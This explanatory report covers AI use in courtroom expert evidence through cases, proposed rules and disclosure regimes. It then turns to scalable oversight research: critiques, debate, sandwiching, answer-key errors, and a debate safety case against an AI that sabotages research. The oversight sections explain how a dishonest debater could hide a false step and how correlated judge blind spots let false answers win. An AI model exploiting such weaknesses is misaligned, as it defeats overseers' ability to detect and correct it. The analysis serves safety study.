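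The department's letter also raised the case of a radiologist who uses AI to analyse an image and then signs the medical record. Courts typically admit such records because a person was involved, and the department worried that Rule 707 would force courts to separate the radiologist's contribution from the AI's. That may often be impossible. But if a radiologist signs a record after accepting everything the AI suggests, the court would admit the AI's conclusion because of her signature, even though no one had checked it.

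On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. A revised draft applied to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required notice to the other side. Under it, a party would ordinarily need an expert to show how the AI had reliably produced the evidence, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee preferred this draft to a stricter version that would have required an expert at trial for cross-examination.

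Under a draft note to the revised rule, judges should usually find that a party has not shown a system that nobody can explain to be reliable. An expert could still show that it is by describing how it was trained and producing validation studies with a low error rate. Judges should also consider whether those studies resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. Because nobody can cross-examine the AI, the note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. An earlier draft also warned them not to assume that such evidence was unreliable.

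The committee planned to hear from technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the work on AI rules as stuck amid protests from lawyers and judges. Even if the committee goes ahead, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says that in May any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect, so federal judges have to use the existing rules for now.

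### Should courts follow the experts' consensus?

All these tests except *Frye* assume that a judge can tell good science from bad. Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in *The Consensus Rule* (2022) that judges and jurors lack the knowledge to do what *Daubert* demands, and that courts should defer to the relevant community of experts. Under his proposal, a jury in a case about whether a drug causes birth defects would decide only whether the scientific community believes that it does, and then accept that answer.

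Cheng's proposal resembles *Frye* but goes further. Under *Frye*, a judge looks at whether experts accept a technique, and the jury can still reject the conclusion a witness draws from it. Cheng's rule would let the expert community's view settle the scientific question, which is close to preempting the jurors, who today weigh the experts' evidence themselves. Expert witnesses would mainly report what their field thinks, so it would matter less which side had found the more persuasive witness.

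Cheng's rule could make some AI evidence easier to handle. If radiologists broadly agree, based on good trials, that a system reliably detects a certain kind of tumour, a jury could accept that without understanding neural networks. But experts need time to form a view, and the company that makes the system may replace it before they do. There will also rarely be a consensus about one patient's scan, so someone would still have to connect the general finding to the case.

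Cheng's rule is harder to defend if the experts took their view from an AI. Suppose 80 out of 100 toxicologists believe a chemical causes cancer and 20 do not. A jury applying the rule would presumably find a consensus. But suppose also that 60 of the 80 accepted the same AI-written summary of the research, and would have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily. Without those 60, there are 20 toxicologists on each side, plus one AI summary that perhaps nobody in the majority checked.

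Lawyers could bring this out by asking how the toxicologists had reached their opinions. Those questions would complicate trials under Cheng's rule, but jurors could handle them better than the toxicology. Jurors would need to find out how many of the 80 had read the studies themselves and whether any had looked for mistakes in the summary.

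## How have courts treated experts who used AI?

Lawyers have begun asking experts how they used AI, usually after noticing something odd in a report or in testimony. Trial judges decided most of the resulting disputes, so other courts are free to disagree with them. The cases are unrepresentative, because experts who use AI well or hide it well rarely appear in judgments.

### Chatbots as a second opinion

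In *Matter of Weber* (New York, 2024), the beneficiary of a family trust sued the trustee. *Garbage in, garbage out* (Whittaker) explains that the beneficiary wanted compensation because the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it. His damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his calculations. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that on the witness stand, the expert could not remember what he had asked Copilot, say what sources it had used, or explain how it worked.

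The judge tried a similar calculation in Copilot several times and got a different answer each time, between about $948,000 and $951,000. When the judge asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them. The judge found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this calculation, and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it. AI wasn't the only problem with the valuation. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI Recent Case Developments* (2025) explains that the court rejected it as unreliable and speculative, and added that the reliance on AI deserved special scrutiny.

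The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter in most damages claims. The missing prompts were a more serious problem, because nobody could tell whether the expert had asked Copilot the right question. The Expert Witness Institute's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* advises against relying on an AI tool unless its results are fully replicable. That seems too strict, since two human valuers rarely produce the same figure either.

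In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), a federal court in New York accepted an expert who had also used a chatbot to check his opinion. The plaintiff blamed an accident on a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, and said its head was only weakly glued to the handle. His expert, a consultant who had designed power tools, thought a pin through the head and handle would be safer. After finishing his report, the expert asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and its answer matched his opinion, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*.

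Harbor Freight argued that this query made the opinion unreliable. The company also objected that the expert had no engineering degree, had designed only power tools and had cited no technical articles, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert’s Opinion as to a Safer Design*. The court let him testify. It saw no sign that he had used ChatGPT to invent authorities, or that the query had made his evidence less reliable.

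The results differed partly because the consultant already had an opinion, and reasons for it that a jury could follow, before he opened ChatGPT. His evidence would have been the same without it. ChatGPT may only have repeated conventional advice about hammers, but the query did no harm. In *Weber*, the judge already doubted the figures, and a check that the expert could not describe did not make them more credible.

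### References to articles that do not exist

*Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic fake videos and recordings, to influence elections. The state's expert on AI and misinformation used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration defending the law. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for another. The expert explained that he had left notes in the draft to add citations, and that the model had apparently generated citations in their place. The state asked to file a corrected version.

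Judge Laura Provinzino refused in January 2025 and excluded all of the expert's evidence. As Dyer and colleagues explain, she stressed that he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury and that courts depend on such signatures to trust what people file. Kennedys' *AI* quotes her remark that an expert on the dangers of AI had succumbed to "the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". An English court repeated the remark later that year in *Ayinde*, a case about lawyers who had cited fake judgments.

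A similar error did less damage in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for copyright infringement. One citation in a declaration by Anthropic's expert linked to a real article but gave it a false title and authors. Dyer and colleagues say the expert used Claude to format her citations, but Anthropic's lawyers told the court that their firm had done so and had missed the error when checking the citations by hand. In May 2025 the court struck out only the paragraph that relied on the citation, but said the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

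A fake citation is some evidence of how carefully an expert checks AI output. An expert who overlooks a nonexistent article in his own field has probably overlooked other errors too, so his endorsement of the rest of the document is worth less. Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, warns experts against assuming that knowing the subject will let them spot mistakes "by eye". The inference is weaker in *Concord*, where the lawyers introduced the error, because the error is better evidence of their checking than of the expert's reasoning.

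*Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care* ended before the judge could rule on the expert's use of AI. The plaintiffs accused an anaesthesia practice in Utah of unlawfully billing public health insurance programmes. At his deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, their expert revealed that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report. The report apparently contained many false quotations and citations. The plaintiffs asked to replace him, while the defendants called the report fraudulent and asked the court to exclude him and award them costs. The court paused the case in August 2025 and, with no objection from either side, dismissed it the next month without deciding whether the report was fraudulent.

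### The Watson Grinding explosion

In 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Federal investigators found that flammable gas had leaked from a hose and ignited when an employee switched on a light. A failure in the gas detection system contributed, according to Irish Legal News' *US*. Survivors sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging that it had not serviced the system properly. 3M denied responsibility and hired an engineer from Knighthawk Engineering as an expert.

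The engineer charged $475 an hour, $90,000 in total, for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like AI output. The lawyers paused the engineer's deposition for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs.

*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes logs in which the engineer asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the explosion. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. This raises doubts about how well he knew the equipment, although the question alone does not show that he couldn't identify it.

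An engineer serving as an expert witness admitted in testimony that ChatGPT had produced most of his report, but he continued to defend his credentials. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). Irish Legal News puts the share at 85 to 90 percent, though neither figure is a court's finding.

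In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30 percent responsible, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. The jury therefore rejected the claim that 3M bore no fault, but the verdict doesn't show whether the prompts influenced the jurors. News coverage of the trial mentions no ruling that excluded the engineer's evidence because he had used AI.

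An AI asked to show that 3M was not at fault would probably have written a report saying so whether or not it was true. Such a report is almost worthless as evidence, although the prompt does not prove its conclusion false. The engineer could have reached the same conclusion independently before he wrote the prompt. His own analysis would then have been the evidence, and a dated record of it would have helped him far more than a polished report.

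Experts tailored their opinions to the side that hired them long before ChatGPT, but they seldom left a written record of doing so. According to Irish Legal News, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers warned others that opponents can subpoena an expert's prompts. It is less certain how often that will work. US federal rules protect drafts of expert reports from disclosure, and an expert might argue that chat logs containing drafts deserve the same protection. That argument is weaker for prompts that ask about facts, such as what a piece of equipment is. If prompts become easy to obtain, experts may write them more neutrally, but they may also delete them, which would leave judges without the prompts, as in *Weber*.

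### Copilot's comments in a social worker's reports

*Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306 was an English family case about three children. The court had already found that the parents had physically abused two of them and an older sibling over a long period. The local authority sought care orders, while the father wanted relatives abroad to look after the children. An independent social worker, acting as an expert, wrote five assessments, including updates, of the parents and of relatives who might take the children in.

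Her first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, in response to questions, she said she had made limited use of Copilot and had not used it for her professional analysis. She also said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes how later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts. One comment recommended a version because it "avoids advocacy" and was "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

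Judge Flexman saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling. He noted that the tool was closed and secure, so there was no risk of publishing confidential material. He also reasoned that a rule requiring experts to account for other people's help with their reports could extend to help from AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that he found AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and therefore could not give it considerable weight.

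The Transparency Project points out that courts usually give an independent social worker's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the local authority's staff. Families also wait longer for a decision while the expert prepares the assessment. If a judge has to discount it, the relatives lose what may have been their best chance of an independent hearing. The leftover comments make it hard to believe that the social worker carefully read what she signed, though they do not show that her recommendations were wrong.

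### Polishing, checking and punishment

Judge Flexman's distinction between language and analysis is sensible but difficult to apply, because asking Copilot for a more balanced tone, unlike correcting spelling, can change what an assessment means. A sentence that makes a grandmother's drinking sound less worrying may affect whether a child goes to live with her. A judge needs to know whether that sentence reflects the social worker's judgment or Copilot's rewording.

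AI transcription can also alter evidence. The Transparency Project describes research by the legal charity JUSTICE on social workers who use AI to record and write up meetings. The tools tend to fill in gaps, and nobody keeps the original audio. A social worker who did not check the notes soon after the meeting may be unable to tell, months later, whether a parent said what the notes attribute to them.

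Courts also distinguish between AI output that experts have checked and output they haven't, but a check may cover only part of the problem. In *Concord*, lawyers checked the citations but missed a faulty one. Even a perfect citation check would show only that the articles exist, not that they support the opinion or that the opinion accounts for contrary evidence. An expert could adopt an AI's mistaken analysis and still pass the check if the references were real.

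Dyer and colleagues conclude that greater errors bring greater penalties. *Kohls* and *Concord* fit that conclusion, but it covers only errors that a court can see. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether an article exists, but finding out whether an expert used her own judgment may require her notes, her prompts and another expert. Courts may therefore punish a false reference more severely than a deeper reliance on AI that leaves no trace.

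Excluding expert evidence gives experts a strong reason to check their work, but it can deprive a court of sound evidence. The expert in *Kohls* stood by his opinions, and the false references did not make them wrong. Giving the evidence less weight is more flexible, especially for a judge like the one in *Cornwall*, who also had reports from a psychologist, the local authority and the children's guardian. It is harder for jurors, who have to work out how much of an expert's report to disregard. Lawyers who obtain an expert's embarrassing prompts may not want the expert excluded. According to Irish Legal News, the plaintiffs' lawyer in the Watson Grinding case called the engineer to testify.

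### Must experts say that they used AI?

England and New South Wales have chosen different ways to make experts' use of AI transparent. In New South Wales, experts need the court's permission to draft their reports with generative AI, according to the Expert Witness Institute's summary of a speech by Sir Geoffrey Vos, then England's most senior civil judge. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, would let experts use AI without permission if they disclose it. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, relies more on experts' own assessment of risk.

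| Rules or guidance | Status | What experts should do |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales practice note | Binding in the state's Supreme Court | Get permission before using generative AI to prepare any of a report, then disclose how they used it |
| Academy of Experts, January 2026 | Professional guidance | Agree high-risk uses with the instructing lawyers, keep records, and check whether the court requires disclosure |
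| Civil Justice Council, early 2026 | Proposal for consultation | Explain any use beyond transcription and administration, and name the tools |
| Civil Justice Council, October 2026 | Recommendation for new rules | Declare any use that "generated or influenced" the substance, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |

New South Wales is even stricter with witnesses who testify about what they saw or did. Their statements must declare that AI did not generate the content, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The council recommends a similar declaration in England, because a court wants these witnesses' own recollections in their own words. Experts, however, may include AI output in their evidence as long as they identify and explain it.

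The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) rates using AI to check grammar or organise documents as low-risk, and using it for analysis on which an opinion will rest as high-risk. Experts who use AI for such analysis should record their prompts. The guidance treats having AI write an entire report as a clear breach of duty, even if the expert edits it afterwards. Experts should also find out how their colleagues used AI on the case and be ready to explain their choice of tool.

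The guidance is less clear about opinions. It states that AI is no substitute for the expert's opinion, yet it lists generating that opinion among the high-risk uses, which are allowed if the lawyers don't object. Lawyers are a weak safeguard because they may welcome a persuasive AI draft. The guidance also tells experts to use the latest version of a tool, but it doesn't tell them to make sure the other side can still test that version later.

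In November 2026, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the council's working group, urged experts to start disclosing AI use without waiting for new rules. So reports that she told a conference of expert witnesses that the main danger was the erosion of independent judgment and "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". She warned that experts who conceal AI use could face searching questions in cross-examination, and advised experts to discuss any planned use with their solicitors first.

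Smith expected a declaration to explain the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for it, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. During its consultation, the council had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto the tool. The name hardly matters when a tool only corrects spelling, but when it is used for analysis, opponents need its name and version to look up its error rate or run their own tests.

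### What disclosure can and cannot do

The main benefit of disclosure is that opponents would no longer have to rely on luck to find out that an expert used AI. In *Weber* and *Khoury*, the use of AI came out only when lawyers questioned the experts. In the Watson Grinding case, a lawyer recognised the style of a document, and in *Cornwall*, the social worker forgot to delete some sentences. A more careful expert could have taken just as much from the AI and left no clue. With early notice, the other side could ask for the prompts and run its own tests. Experts who know that others will read their prompts also have a reason to write fairer ones.

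The council described several drawbacks of disclosure in its interim report. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, people may not be able to tell when they have used it. Lawyers may also ask more questions about each declaration, which takes up the court's time. The council considered these drawbacks good reasons not to require declarations from lawyers for most documents, since a named lawyer already takes responsibility for those documents. It saw a stronger case for requiring declarations from experts, partly because secret AI use could give one side's expert an unfair advantage over the other's.

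Disclosing AI use may also hurt honest experts. In *Ferlito*, the consultant's harmless question to ChatGPT gave Harbor Freight another reason to attack his evidence. An expert who expects such attacks may stop using AI even where it would catch mistakes, or may stop admitting to it. A disclosure is also useful only if it is accurate. The social worker in *Cornwall* disclosed that she had used Copilot but said she had kept it out of her analysis. Without prompts or earlier drafts, the court had to judge that claim partly from sentences she had left in by accident.

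The council's phrase "generated or influenced" is also unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what counts as influence, since even routine preparation and research might. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for articles about collapsed roofs, and one of them changes her mind about the cause. The AI influenced her opinion, but she can defend it in court by citing the article alone. If she has to declare that search, she may also have to declare an ordinary internet search that displayed an AI summary. Courts could then receive so many declarations that they stop paying attention to them.

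A narrow reading of "influenced" would miss more serious cases. Like the shoppers who chose between identical stockings, a radiologist may not realise what affected her judgment of a scan. If the rule requires her to declare only the influence she noticed, she can comply fully and still give the court a false impression.

New South Wales avoids part of this problem by focusing on how experts prepare a report rather than on what influenced them. But a court there must decide whether to allow AI before anyone knows how well it will work on the case, and a busy expert may find it easier not to ask for permission. An expert could also take an idea from a chatbot and write it up in her own words, and the parties would then have to argue about whether she needed permission.

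A simpler rule would require experts to disclose any AI output they saw on the question the court asked them, whether or not they think it influenced them. The radiologist would have to mention the AI result for the scan, but the engineer would not have to declare a search for background reading. The consultant in *Ferlito* would have to disclose his question to ChatGPT, but he could show that he had finished his report first. The rule would still depend on experts' honesty, and people would argue about what the question was. But experts can usually remember what they looked at, or find it in their records, more reliably than they can judge what changed their minds.

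## Do plans for overseeing advanced AI depend on independent human experts?

Companies that build AI systems also depend on people's judgment. To train a language model, they often have people compare pairs of its answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. If people cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, this training can reward the wrong one. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard or too long to judge unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several of these methods, which use AI to help people judge.

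Human experts can do three jobs in these plans. They can judge whether a particular answer is right, supply the correct answers that researchers use to score an experiment, and assess whether an oversight method's results in experiments are a good guide to how it will work on questions that nobody can yet answer. A plan can do without experts in one of these jobs and still depend on them in another.

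### Critiques that point out flaws

In the simplest method, one AI writes an answer, a second AI lists possible flaws in it, and a person checks the list before deciding whether to accept the answer. Finding a bug in a thousand lines of code can take hours, but confirming one someone has pointed out may take a minute. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw AI-written critiques noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries.

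Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who used it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that reviewers working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

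An expert who works with a critic has to tell real flaws from imaginary ones and catch some of the flaws the critic misses. Suppose she would catch 40 of 100 wrong answers on her own. With a critic, she confirms 90 percent of those it points out but catches only 20 percent of the rest, because she has come to expect a warning. If the critic points out 70, she catches 63 of those and 6 of the rest, for a total of 69. If it shares most of the first model's blind spots and points out only 20, she catches 18 of those and 16 of the rest, for a total of 34, which is fewer than she would catch alone.

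The bad case is plausible because models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. A company can find out which case it is in only by testing the expert and the critic on answers it already knows are wrong. Somebody therefore has to know the right answers without getting them from the same AI.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which one wins. Suppose they disagree about whether a trial shows that a drug works. The system arguing that it doesn't picks out a weak step, such as the way the trial counted patients who dropped out, and the two then argue only about that step. They keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. During training, the winner gets the reward.

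Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In their main demonstration, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two AI debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge can settle much harder questions than she could check alone. The proof assumes that she correctly answers the small question left at the end of the debate.

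Later experiments used human judges and reading tests. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about long stories they had not read, while human debaters who had read them argued for different answers. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate, while the figures for AI judges were 48 and 76 percent.

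Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks that year, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy when the adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

This limits how much we can learn about experts from the reading tests. A debater can often settle a dispute about a story by quoting it, but a layperson may see everything in a scan that the radiologist sees and still not understand it, and quotation won't help with that. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say that the gains in accuracy had not so far carried over to set-ups where the debaters had little or no extra information.

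A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), is closer to the problem of expertise because people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. The researchers compared the judges' answers with their prior beliefs to avoid crediting debate with knowledge the judges already had. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker AI judges did not improve. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their statistical test (p = 1.0) provides no evidence for this. On the main questions, the human judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time after hearing both sides.

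Debate may also work less well as the systems get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who used four games, including debate, to measure how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one. They rated the systems the way chess players are rated. At a 400-point gap, where the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other games. Success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew.

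If both debaters are copies of one model, they may accept the same false premise and argue about something else. The judge then never hears an objection to it. A judge who knows the subject could raise the objection herself, but probably not if she learned the subject from the same model. Debate therefore needs a judge whose mistakes differ from the debaters', at least on the points that neither debater will bring up.

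### Sandwiching and the answer key

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing oversight methods on tasks where an AI knows more than most people but less than experts, an approach called sandwiching. Non-experts work with the AI to get the best answers they can. Experts take no part until the end, when researchers score the results against the experts' answers. If the non-experts do as well as the experts, the method might also help experts oversee an AI that knows more than they do.

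Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of such a plan in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about difficult exam questions and about long stories that they had too little time to read properly. They did much better than people without the assistant and better than the assistant alone. The researchers took the correct answers from existing tests, so they relied on experts for the answer key but didn't need any to judge participants' work.

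A sandwiching experiment can fail if the experts used AI to write the answer key. Suppose an AI gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and the experts start from its answers but correct only ten of the mistakes. A participant who copies every answer from the AI will score 90, although only 80 of the answers are correct. A participant who corrects all 20 mistakes will also score 90, because ten of her correct answers don't match the key. Researchers therefore can't use the scores to distinguish perfect oversight from no oversight.

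Answer keys contain plenty of errors even without AI. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, the collection from which Bowman's team took its exam questions, contain errors. Harder tests can be worse, because fewer people can check them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 expert-written physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An AI's answers to 98 of them had been marked wrong. The researchers attributed 86 of these to errors in the question or its key, 4 to the grading and only 8 to the AI. Once they removed the 86 questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 percent. They also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids.

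The audit of the 98 questions covered only cases where the AI and the answer key disagreed, so it would have missed any question where both gave the same wrong answer. Correcting a key in this way can therefore raise an AI's score but will seldom lower it.

Some benchmark makers don't publish enough information for others to check their answer keys. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that among the benchmarks the research group Epoch AI recently reviewed, it verified one, found three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four because they provided too little information.

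### When the AI corrected the physicists

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Many were variations on calculations that the specialists had already published. One moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, and a physicist who had worked on the original took about a day to solve it.

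OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The specialists who wrote the answer key had been less reliable than the AI, but they were still good judges of a disagreement because they could recheck a calculation and see where it had gone wrong.

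However, they looked only because the AI disagreed. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, and if one of them took a wrong formula from an AI, Astra might have used the same formula and the two answers would have matched. That is probably rare in this collection, since two calculations seldom reach the same wrong number by accident. It would be harder to rule out if the answers were yes or no.

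Chandra and colleagues also used AI agents, including Astra and two of the other models they were testing, to write the evaluation code, analyse the results and help prepare the paper. The risk that this hid a mistake in a tested model's favour seems small, because they published the problems and anybody can run the test again. In a study of open-ended work, an evaluator who relied on the tested model's analysis might have no comparable way to discover such a mistake.

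### Sending doubtful answers to people

Researchers can also divide the checking between people and AI. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model, using careful human raters' labels of "accurate" or "inaccurate" as the answer key. An AI fact-checker agreed with the key on 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of ordinary online workers.

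The researchers ran the AI many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the workers' majority vote. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the workers 71.3 percent, so combining them worked better than using either alone, with 89.3 percent accuracy across all sentences. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when workers also saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict.

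Seeing more of the AI's work didn't help. When workers saw its verdict and reasoning, they became more accurate on the doubtful sentences it had judged correctly and less accurate on those it had got wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, made no clear difference. By a later round, the workers' average unaided accuracy on the full set had risen with practice from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

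The arrangement's weakness, which its overall accuracy hides, is that people don't check the sentences the AI is confident about. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 or so went unchecked, and replacing the online workers with experts would not catch them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people had less to add on a broader set of tasks. Combining their judgments with the AI's raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have raised accuracy by no more than 8.9 points. The people in such experiments are often not experts, and experts might be right about more of the cases that an AI gets wrong.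 But experts who have absorbed the AI's view of a subject would be right about fewer of those cases, however much they know.

### A safety case that depends on its judges

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined what debate would have to achieve in practice. They sketched a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

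The argument has four parts. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can. When they play that well, honest answers nearly always win. Further training during use stops the system from becoming less honest. The company uses the system only where a small share of wrong answers cannot cause a disaster.

Human judges matter most to the claim that honest answers win debates. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go, in which one game between strong players shows which moves were good without anyone exploring all the alternatives. The authors assume that judges who examined every possible argument and counterargument would mostly reach the truth. A debate reaches the same result with less work. If people would make the same mistake after examining everything, a well-played debate will reproduce it.

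An AI model trained to imitate human judges would judge most of the debates, so the safety case needs evidence that the humans judge accurately enough and that the model imitates them closely enough. If people misjudge 5 percent of questions and the model departs from them on another 5 percent, up to 10 percent of its judgments could be wrong.

Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates to measure how well people judge. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, although people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. In other subjects, they could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the judges' error rate would have to be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind yet.

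Researchers hope to improve the human judges of AI debates by giving them better tools and choosing the right number and type of people. If those tools include an AI related to the debaters, the judges may do better on average but acquire the debaters' blind spots. Trial debates would reveal these blind spots only if the researchers knew the right answers from another source.

The safety case also assumes that debaters can expose each other's mistakes. A dishonest debater might offer a hundred-step argument with one false step, so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. A judge who checked one step at random would find it one time in a hundred. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate will remove the advantage of this tactic. A more skilful judge would help only a little, since the hard part is finding the false step.

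*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such safety cases for departing from established practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system they have already built. The criticism applies to the judges as well as the machine. Jain's online workers responded differently to the same help once they had more practice, so trial debates held before a system is deployed may not reflect how its judges behave a year later.

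### Is a weak judge good enough?

Supporters of these methods can reply that the AI systems do the difficult work, so human judges don't need to be brilliant, only somewhat better than chance at the small questions that remain. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also describes formal methods in which a computer program checks claims and can catch a false one with only a few human judgments.

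The reply is right about random errors but not about errors that follow a pattern. Compare two judges:

| Judge | Right on most questions (90% of them) | Right on the rest (10%) | Right overall | Questions on which truth pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak everywhere | 60% | 60% | 60% | All |
| Strong with a blind spot | 95% | 45% | 90% | Nine tenths |

The weak judge is wrong far more often than the strong one, but she rewards true answers more often than false ones on every kind of question, so with enough debates, training should push the AI towards the truth. On a tenth of the questions, the strong judge rewards false answers more often than true ones, and more training only makes the AI better at winning with them. A judge can therefore be weak, but she has to be better than chance on each kind of question the AI will face, and even a very good average score can't show that she is.

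Repeated checks also help less when their errors are not independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the human as a fallible verifier and bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 20 and 10 percent, a false claim survives one round at most 30 percent of the time, and three independent rounds at most 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). But if the person makes the same mistake in each round, perhaps because she asks the same AI for help, three rounds may be no better than one.

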